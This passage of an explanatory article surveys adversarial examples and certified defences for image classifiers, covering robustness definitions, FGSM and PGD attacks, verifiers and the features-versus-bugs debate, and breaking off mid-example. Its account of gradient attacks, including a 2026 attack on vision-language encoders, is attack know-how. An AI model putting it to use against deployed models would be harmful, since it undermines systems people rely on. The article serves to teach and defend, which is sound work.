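# Adversarial examples and the first certified defences for image classifiers

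## Image classifiers, small perturbations and three kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. In the usual demonstration, given in Mądry and Kolter's conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005 is added, the photograph looks the same, but the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The pattern is calculated from the network itself. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) notes that random noise fools a classifier only a small fraction of the time.

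Researchers first saw adversarial examples in deep neural networks in 2013. Some of the defences developed since then are empirical, meaning that the network has withstood the attacks tried on it. Others are certified, meaning that a mathematical proof shows that no attack of a stated size can succeed on a given image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Such a proof requires an exact definition of what the network computes and what counts as a small change.

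### From pixels to logits

A computer stores a greyscale image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three per pixel, for red, green and blue. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and write x for the resulting list.

In the notation of *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), a feed-forward network alternates affine layers with ReLUs. An affine layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, giving Wz + b, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, is also affine, but it reuses the same few weights in many places. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Without the ReLUs, the layers would be equivalent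 to a single affine layer. The last layer has no ReLU after it and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

What matters for robustness is the gap between logits. The margin against a rival class is the true class's logit minus the rival's, and the network is right exactly when every margin is positive. A toy network with two inputs is enough to see most of the later difficulties:

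h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), margin = 3.5 − h1 − h2.

At the input (0, 0), both hidden neurons are at 0 and the margin is 3.5. At (1, 0), both are at 1 and the margin drops to 1.5.

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is, and the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, then takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class y. Written with the margins m_j against each rival j, it is

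$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

If the true class has logit 4 and the other two classes have logits 2 and 1, the true class has probability 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the logits change to 2, 3 and 1, the classifier predicts the wrong class and the loss rises to 1.41.

The loss depends on both the weights and the image, and backpropagation can compute its gradient with respect to either. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights slightly against the gradient, which lowers the loss. An attacker who knows the weights can instead hold them fixed and move the pixels along the gradient, which raises the loss. Teaching slides from Interactive Audio Lab, a university group, describe ordinary gradient descent as moving the decision boundary and the attack as moving the data point. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes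 the image in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps.

### How small is small

An attacker with no limit could simply replace the pig with an airliner. So the attacker gets a budget, the perturbation radius ε, and the most common rule for spending it is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The images that obey the rule form the ℓ∞ ball around x:

$$B(x, \varepsilon) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}.$$

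The ℓ∞ ball is a box with one dimension for each pixel value. The values can all change at once, and each can increase or decrease independently.

Nearly all experiments use a few public image collections. The radii below come from the main results of Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), *CTBENCH*.

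| Dataset | What it holds | Classes | Typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale, 28×28 pixels | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| SVHN | digits from photographed house numbers, colour, 32×32 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Tiny ImageNet | colour photographs of many kinds of object, 64×64 | 200 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet | full-size photographs, shrunk to 64×64 by Gowal and colleagues | 1,000 | 1/255 |

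MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet differ greatly in difficulty even without an attacker. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN7, with ordinary training, correctly classified 99.50% of test images on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet.

The radii differ too, and the MNIST one allows plainly visible changes. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black background to 0.3 and lower a white pen stroke to 0.7, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.4. A person would notice the grey at once but would still read the digit. The upper limit is 0.5, where, as Li and colleagues remark, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform half-grey and no classifier could do better than guess. The changes on CIFAR-10 are slight. A radius of 2/255 lets a mid-grey value of 128 vary between 126 and 130, which is almost impossible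 to see. A radius of 8/255 lets it vary between 120 and 136, about 3% of the full range in either direction, which may show as faint grain to someone who knows where to look.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each may change by at most 8/255, it can take up to 17 settings, so the ball around one picture contains roughly 10^3780 images. Nobody can test a defence on all of them, and even a million tests would cover only a tiny fraction.

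### Robust training as a game with two moves

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the robust version, which most later work has adopted:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big].$$

For each training image x with label y, the attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the image in the ball around x on which the network's loss is highest. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that make this worst loss small on average. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses that, because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the weights. Robustness in this sense therefore does not depend on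 keeping the network secret.

The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly because the loss depends on thousands of pixel values and has many local maxima. Finding the largest one is too slow to repeat for every image at every training step, so in practice researchers use an estimate, which can be too high or too low.

An attack finds an image in the ball, so the loss on that image is a lower bound on the maximum loss over the ball; a better attack might find one with a higher loss. A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the set of outputs the network can produce over the ball with a larger, simpler set and taking the worst case there. Since the larger set contains every real output, its worst case is at least as bad as the true one.

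The toy network shows both. In the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]. When both ReLUs are active, h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. The smallest margin in the ball is therefore 1.5, so the network is safe. An attack that stops early, at (0.5, 0), finds a margin of 2.5. A crude relaxation allows h1 and h2 to equal 2 at the same time, although h1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and h2 = 2 requires (1, −1). Its worst margin is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. With a single rival class, the cross-entropy loss is 0.08 for the attack, 0.20 for the true worst case, and 0.97 for the relaxation.

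Adversarial training minimises a lower estimate of the maximum loss in the ball, so the estimate can be low even when the ball contains a worse image that training has not found. Certified training, in its original form, minimises an upper estimate, which the true maximum cannot exceed. The drawback, as the toy example shows, is that the trainer may be guarding against errors that no image in the ball can cause.

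### What a verifier can promise

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an image, its label and a radius, and returns "verified" or "not verified". It is sound if it never returns "verified" when the ball contains an image that fools the network, and complete if it never returns "not verified" when the ball is safe. The crude relaxation above is sound but incomplete, since it fails to verify a network that is safe. Li and colleagues describe soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives. They also observe that an attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would be a complete verifier, but no practical gradient attack has that guarantee. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 starting points, at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive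 search then found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

Completeness also requires enough time. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, used a relaxation if time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if the relaxation failed too. The result is sound but pessimistic. Soundness also has a practical gap, because the proofs tend to assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Li and colleagues list this among the open problems.

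### Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy

Papers on the subject report up to three percentages for each network. Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a sound verifier proves that the prediction is correct over the whole ball. Some papers report the verified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

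The goal is to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images whose ball contains no misclassified image. It is at least as high as certified accuracy, because the verifier is sound and every image with a proof therefore counts towards it. It cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, since any image that counts towards it survives every attack within the ball. Clean accuracy is at least as high as adversarial accuracy because the ball includes the unaltered image.

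Suppose a network correctly classifies 80 of 100 unperturbed test images. An attack finds a fooling image for 12 of the 80, so adversarial accuracy is 68%. A verifier then proves 60 of the remaining 68 safe. For the other 8, the attack failed but the verifier found no proof of safety, so true robust accuracy is somewhere from 60% to 68%. If it is 65%, a better attack would fool the network on 3 of the 8, and the other 5 are safe but this verifier can't prove it. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound and a tighter verifier can raise the lower bound, but neither bound can pass 65%.

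Real results have the same shape. One of the better certified networks of Mao and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, has a clean accuracy of 78.82%, an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. The unsettled part is 3.28 points, or 328 of the 10,000 test images. (Mao and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of truly robust images, but they compute it by running attacks, so the number they print is an upper limit like any other.)

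The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy can be far wider. For a network of the same design trained against PGD, they report 88.67% clean, 72.41% adversarial and roughly 0% certified accuracy. They gave their verifier 1,000 seconds per image and stopped after it certified none of the first 10. This doesn't show that the network is fragile, because its true robust accuracy could be close to 72% without anyone being able to prove it. The 72.41% may also overstate the network's robustness, because a weak or badly tuned attack can make a poor defence look good, as Locus Lab (2019) warns in its tutorial. An adversarial accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

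Certified accuracy also has a floor that a classifier can reach without using the image at all. A program that answers "seven" to every image is perfectly robust, and on MNIST it would have a certified accuracy of about 10%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a program that always gives the same answer would have a certified accuracy of 0.1%.

### What the ball leaves out

"Certified at 8/255" applies only to the ball of that radius around each test image. For a picture outside the test set, one can run the verifier to learn whether the prediction is constant over the ball around it, but without a label, the result does not show whether that prediction is correct.

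The ball also doesn't contain every change that a person would ignore. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the left turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to white, a change of 1 where the budget is 0.3. The shifted digit therefore lies far outside the ball, though it looks the same to a person. Rotations can fall outside it too, and Mądry and Kolter report that a rotation combined with a shift is enough to fool state-of-the-art vision models. A sticker on a road sign changes few pixels but changes them completely. Photographing an object from a new angle changes nearly all of them, and the 2018 lecture notes mention 3D-printed objects that classifiers get wrong from many angles and under different lighting. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack.

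Mądry and colleagues, who used the ℓ∞ ball, left fuller notions of visual similarity to future work. The tutorial chapter describes the set that really matters, all the images a human would call reasonably the same, as extremely hard to characterise. The ball is easier to define and compute with. Proofs also exist for some other kinds of change, including rotations. Li and colleagues describe methods that divide the range of angles into tiny intervals and bound how much the image can change within each. This works because the methods only have to divide up one number, the angle, rather than the thousands that make up an image.

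## The discovery of adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

Spammers were fooling classifiers years before anyone fooled a deep network. They disguised words that filters associated with spam, or padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) turned this practice into a general method. Earlier research on evasion had covered linear classifiers and some convex ones. The new method worked on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks and support vector machines, then a common alternative.

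Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that give each sample a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts with a malicious sample and moves it in small steps down the gradient of the score. If the sample strays further than a set distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The score is unreliable far from the training data, so Biggio and colleagues added a term that draws the sample towards regions where legitimate samples are common. Their main test was on malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but can't remove any. They also considered an attacker who doesn't know the classifier's weights and instead trains a substitute on similar data, then attacks the substitute, hoping the result also fools the real classifier.

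The same paper includes a demonstration on handwritten digits. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, any person would read the image as a "3", but a support vector machine classified it as a "7". The distance limit represented the attacker's effort, and the change didn't have to be invisible. A different group produced invisible changes to photographs in the same year.

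### The closest image with the wrong label

A network that classifies new photographs well ought to give the same answer for two photographs that look identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by searching for the smallest change r that makes a network f assign an image x to a chosen wrong class l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

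Here m is the number of pixel values and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This measure can stay small even if a few pixels change a lot, as long as the others barely change, whereas the ℓ∞ rule caps the change to every pixel separately.

The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for an optimiser because the predicted class jumps from one value to another with no gradient in between. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised

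$$c\,\|r\| + L(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{with} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The loss L is calculated for the wrong label l, so reducing it makes the network more confident in l. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and the network still classifies it correctly, while if c is too low, the network answers l but the distortion is larger than necessary. The search therefore tries different values of c to find a small change that still works. For each value, it runs a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. Because the loss has many local minima, the adversarial example it finds may not be the closest one to the original image.

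The search succeeded for every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, on every network. The networks included AlexNet, a convolutional network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The paper showed a set of randomly chosen photographs, each altered so slightly that the two versions look the same, and AlexNet classified all the altered ones as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.0065, which is less than two steps of an 8-bit image. Szegedy and colleagues also altered images of cars so that a car detector no longer recognised them. The detector was built on a network of about a billion parameters, which other researchers had trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube.

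On MNIST, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to 0% was 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 0.065 for one with two layers of 200. A linear classifier with no hidden layer needed 0.062, so the problem evidently did not require depth. An extreme penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but it then got 20% of unaltered test digits wrong. Random noise had a much weaker effect. Accuracy was still 51% with noise of standard deviation 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

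### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool one network would also fool others, which would rarely happen if each network had its own accidental weak spots. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered the test images to fool the first network and gave them to the other two.

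The smallest changes that fooled the first network every time gave an error rate of 26.2% on a second network trained on the same half of the data, but only 5.9% on a third trained on the other half. Random noise of similar size caused an error rate of 2.4%, not much lower than the third network's. Enlarging the changes by about two thirds, to a distortion of 0.1, without altering their direction raised the error rates to 98% and 43% respectively, while random noise of that size still caused errors of less than 3%. Changes made to fool one network can therefore fool others, a property known as transfer. Keeping a network's weights secret thus offers limited protection, since an attacker can train a substitute, as Biggio and colleagues had envisaged.

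Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be like the rational numbers, which are found arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. That would explain how a network could do well on a test set and still have an adversarial image next to nearly every test image. They said they didn't know how common such images were.

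### A first limit on instability by calculation

The 2013 paper also has a calculation that goes in the direction of a proof. A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the smallest such number is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. A ReLU doesn't stretch anything, and neither does max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. For a whole network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid constant:

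$$\|\phi(x+r) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K \,\|r\|_2.$$

This proves safety for the toy network of the previous section. Its first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The final step, which subtracts h1 and h2, also has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so the margin has a constant of 2. No point in the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) is further from the centre than √2, so the margin can drop from 3.5 by at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83 and stays above 0.67. The bound is loose, since the true minimum is 1.5, but it is positive, whereas the crude relaxation gave −0.5.

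Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for AlexNet's eight layers with weights. Their product is about 793,000, ignoring the network's normalisation layers. If the margin on a photograph is 10, the bound guarantees only that changes with a total length below 10/(√2 × 793,000), or about 0.000009, can't alter the classification. The factor of √2 is needed because two logits can move in opposite directions. The changes that fooled AlexNet had an average length of about 2.5, assuming an input of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. The calculation doesn't show whether changes between these two lengths can fool the network.

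The bound is loose mostly because it multiplies the layers' worst cases. The product would be accurate only if the direction that each layer stretches most came out as the direction that the next layer stretches most, through all eight layers. Szegedy and colleagues therefore pointed out that a small bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't imply that they exist. They proposed penalising each layer's bound during training, an idea that later led to networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

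### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, not because they are extremely non-linear, as many people had thought. Goodfellow and colleagues also rejected the idea that adversarial examples are scattered among ordinary inputs like the rational numbers among the reals.

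Their argument starts with a linear score, w·x, the sum of each pixel value multiplied by its weight. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel contributes ε times the size of its weight, so with n pixels and an average weight size of m, the total is εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

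An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Take a score whose weights are all either 0.05 or −0.05, and let ε be 0.1. Each pixel can shift the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and if they all push in the same direction, the total is 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1. About half of the contributions cancel the other half. The average shift is zero and its typical size, the standard deviation, is √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, so neither is easier to see, but the aligned one is √784 = 28 times as powerful. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the ratio would be 55, and for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels it would be 388. (These ratios are the maximum, which requires weights of equal size. Unequal weights reduce them.)

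This explains why random noise had little effect in the earlier experiments. It also explains why adversarial examples surprise people so much, because nothing in ordinary three-dimensional experience resembles hundreds of imperceptible effects adding up in the same direction.

Deep networks aren't linear, but a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers choose such components because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and expected that a perturbation calculated as if the network were linear would substantially reduce its accuracy.

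### The fast gradient sign method

The calculation treats the loss as linear near the image. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so that g_i says how fast the loss rises as pixel value i increases. For a small change δ,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Each term involves a single pixel value, so an attacker can maximise them one at a time. If g_i is positive, the best permitted choice is δ_i = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is δ_i = −ε. Together, these choices give the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

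$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values |g_i|. The size of g_i affects how much a pixel contributes to this rise, but not how far the pixel moves. The attack takes one run of backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many runs for each value of c.

The best-known adversarial example comes from this paper. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, recognised correctly. They added the sign pattern multiplied by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image. The pattern alone looks like coloured static. The altered photograph looks like the original, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon.

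On MNIST, at ε = 0.25, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the attacked test images wrong. A maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Averaging twelve such networks didn't help much, since an attack on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate. A model built from radial basis functions, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, got 55.4% of the attacked images wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. It was a poor general classifier, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't get deeper networks with similar components to fit even the training data well.

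Because FGSM takes little computation, they could generate new adversarial examples at every step of training. They gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. The maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A larger network trained this way also made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary digits, averaging 0.78% against 0.94% for the original. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the FGSM error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This may be because random noise barely changes the score, as in the 784-pixel example, and so gives the network little to learn from.

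The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, and such networks soon faced much harder tests from attacks that repeat the gradient step many times. Even under FGSM, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%.

### Where the attack is also a proof

For a linear classifier with two classes, there is no such doubt. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let the score be w·x + b, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score. The margin is y(w·x + b). A perturbation within the ball changes it by y·Σ w_i δ_i, and no term of the sum can be lower than −ε|w_i|. So for every image in the ball,

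$$\text{margin} \ge y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

This is a proof of the kind a verifier provides. FGSM reaches exactly this value, because the gradient of the loss is a multiple of −y·w and its sign tells the attacker to take the lowest choice for every pixel. The lower bound from the proof and the upper bound from the attack are the same number, and adversarial accuracy equals certified accuracy. (If pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, each one moves as far as it is allowed to, and the result is still exact.)

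In the 784-pixel example, the absolute weights sum to 39.2. An image with a margin of 5 keeps a margin of at least 1.08 at ε = 0.1 and is safe up to ε = 5/39.2 ≈ 0.128. An image with a margin of 3 is not safe at ε = 0.1, and FGSM produces a misclassified version of it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a real classifier of this type to tell threes from sevens. It had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Because FGSM is exact for this type of classifier, the classifier's true robust accuracy at that ε is 1%.

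In a deep network, the gradient describes only the linear piece on which the image lies. Every ReLU that switches on or off within the ball starts a new piece with a different gradient. This can make an attack miss much smaller margins, as the toy network shows. At the point (−0.5, 0), both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are −0.5, so both ReLUs are off and the gradient is exactly zero. FGSM leaves the point where it is and finds a margin of 3.5. But the ball of radius 1 around it also contains (0.5, 1), where h1 is 1.5 and the margin is 2. If the constant in the margin were 1 instead of 3.5, the network would misclassify that second point, with a margin of −0.5, but FGSM would still find a margin of 1.

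The proof fails for the same reason. The expression ε·Σ|g_i| bounds the change in a function only if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. The gradient may be small at the centre and large a short distance away. A valid bound has to cover every piece that the ball touches, and in a large network the ball can touch an enormous number of pieces.

### Linearity or useful features

The linear explanation also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its end point, adversarial images fill broad regions, and these regions will overlap for networks that have learned similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing different models' wrong answers to the same attacked images. When a maxout network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time, compared with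 about 11% for random guessing among the nine wrong digits. The radial basis network agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the transfer, but not all of it.

This leaves open why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found an answer in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For labels y of 1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

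$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training optimises a network only for accuracy, so it does not penalise the use of such features.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model in which the data form two bell-shaped clusters. In a small case of this model, a classifier uses two measurements to tell cats from dogs. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second separates the classes better, because their averages are four standard deviations apart instead of two. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score x1 + 40·x2 and an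 accuracy of 98.7%. If an attacker can change each measurement by 0.2, the score can drop by 0.2 × 41 = 8.2, and accuracy falls to 7.6%. A classifier that ignores the second measurement has an accuracy of only 84.1%, but keeps 78.8% under the same attack. The weight of 40 maximises accuracy on unaltered data, so it is not a training error.

To find out whether real image collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each of an ordinary network's training images until the network assigned it to a different class, then changed its label to match. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, the new class depended on the old one, so all images of one class received the same wrong label. To a person, nearly all the images in both collections are mislabelled. The researchers then trained new networks on these collections and tested them on unaltered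 images with the correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because every training picture of a dog is labelled "cat", so a network that learns from the visible dog will classify real dogs as cats. It can classify real cats correctly only if the tiny changes that switched the first network's answer from "dog" to "cat" contain something that real cat pictures also contain.

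In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they started with an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The new image thus kept mainly the features the robust network relied on. Networks trained on these images in the usual way, without attacks, had good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked test images. Their architecture was also standard, so only the data had changed. Near-linearity in the architecture therefore can't be sufficient to cause the vulnerability seen in practice.

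I would be wrong, however, to treat the two accounts as rivals on every point.

The linear account explains how small changes combine into a large one, and the feature account explains why training gives weight to patterns that small changes can reverse. Both apply to the linear classifier in the example of cats and dogs.

### Replies to the feature experiment

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the researchers independently reproduced the experiments with mislabelled images and that no attempt at replication failed, but researchers disagreed about what the results meant.

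The altered images might have contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. Trained on the collection with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real test images, so some of the 63.3% may have come from such traces. Trained on the collection with fixed labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label result in the table, though lower, is therefore the stronger evidence.

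Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace attributed this to distillation, in which the new network learns from the labels what the first network had learned. On this reading, the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is another case of learning from a different network's errors.

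The most damaging reply to a strong reading of the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the right answer. At ε = 8/255, his attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on its target, but the images fooled a newly trained network in the intended way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the paper's experiment by training a new network on his own images, with each class given a fixed wrong label. The network scored 2.5% on the real test set, so these perturbations contained nothing useful to learn.

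Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile features. The images are almost uniformly black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was vulnerable because of this overfitting, and changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01.

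In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can also be bugs and said they had never meant to deny it. They argued that fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace's. Nakkiran's labels agree with the first network's predictions too, yet a new network learns almost nothing from them about the real task, so agreement with another network's predictions can't be the whole explanation. This answer seems fair, and the result also supports their account of transfer, since the perturbations that didn't transfer were the ones from which the new network learned almost nothing.

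### The cause, and current vision models

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, and they propose superposition as another possible cause. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the concepts can't all be at right angles, so moving along one also changes the readings on others. For example, three directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, and moving one unit along any of them changes the reading on each of the other two by −0.5. With thousands of overlapping directions, an attacker could combine many small changes of this kind, much as FGSM combines many small pixel changes.

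In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is weaker for full-sized networks than for small ones. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) claim more modestly that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, which they show in synthetic settings. They present this as a complement to explanations based on data or architecture.

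*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity, non-robust features, the geometry of high-dimensional decision boundaries and large singular values among the explanations for adversarial examples. The singular-value explanation goes back to the bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. They usually pass a picture through a vision encoder, a network that converts it into numbers for the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a gradient attack on the encoder alone, so the attacker doesn't have to run backpropagation through the much larger language model, and concludes that current models remain vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*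 (2025) compared the open models LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision and found that higher standard accuracy doesn't always bring greater robustness. Neither is a current flagship system, and an attacker without access to a model's weights would have to rely on attacks that transfer from another model or on repeated queries. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) try to protect vision-language models without retraining them, by rephrasing the user's question, splitting it into parts and combining the answers. They report consistent gains against several attacks but don't prove robustness.

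## Adversarial training, and defences that stronger attacks broke

The 17.9% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues reached with FGSM training applies only to an attacker who takes a single step. Training can lower this error rate without making the network robust, simply by changing the shape of the loss so that one step along the gradient no longer leads to the images that fool the network.

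This can happen with a single pixel. Let s be the change to that pixel as a fraction of ε, from −1 to 1, and let the network's margin be

margin = 2 − 6s + 12·ReLU(s − 0.5).

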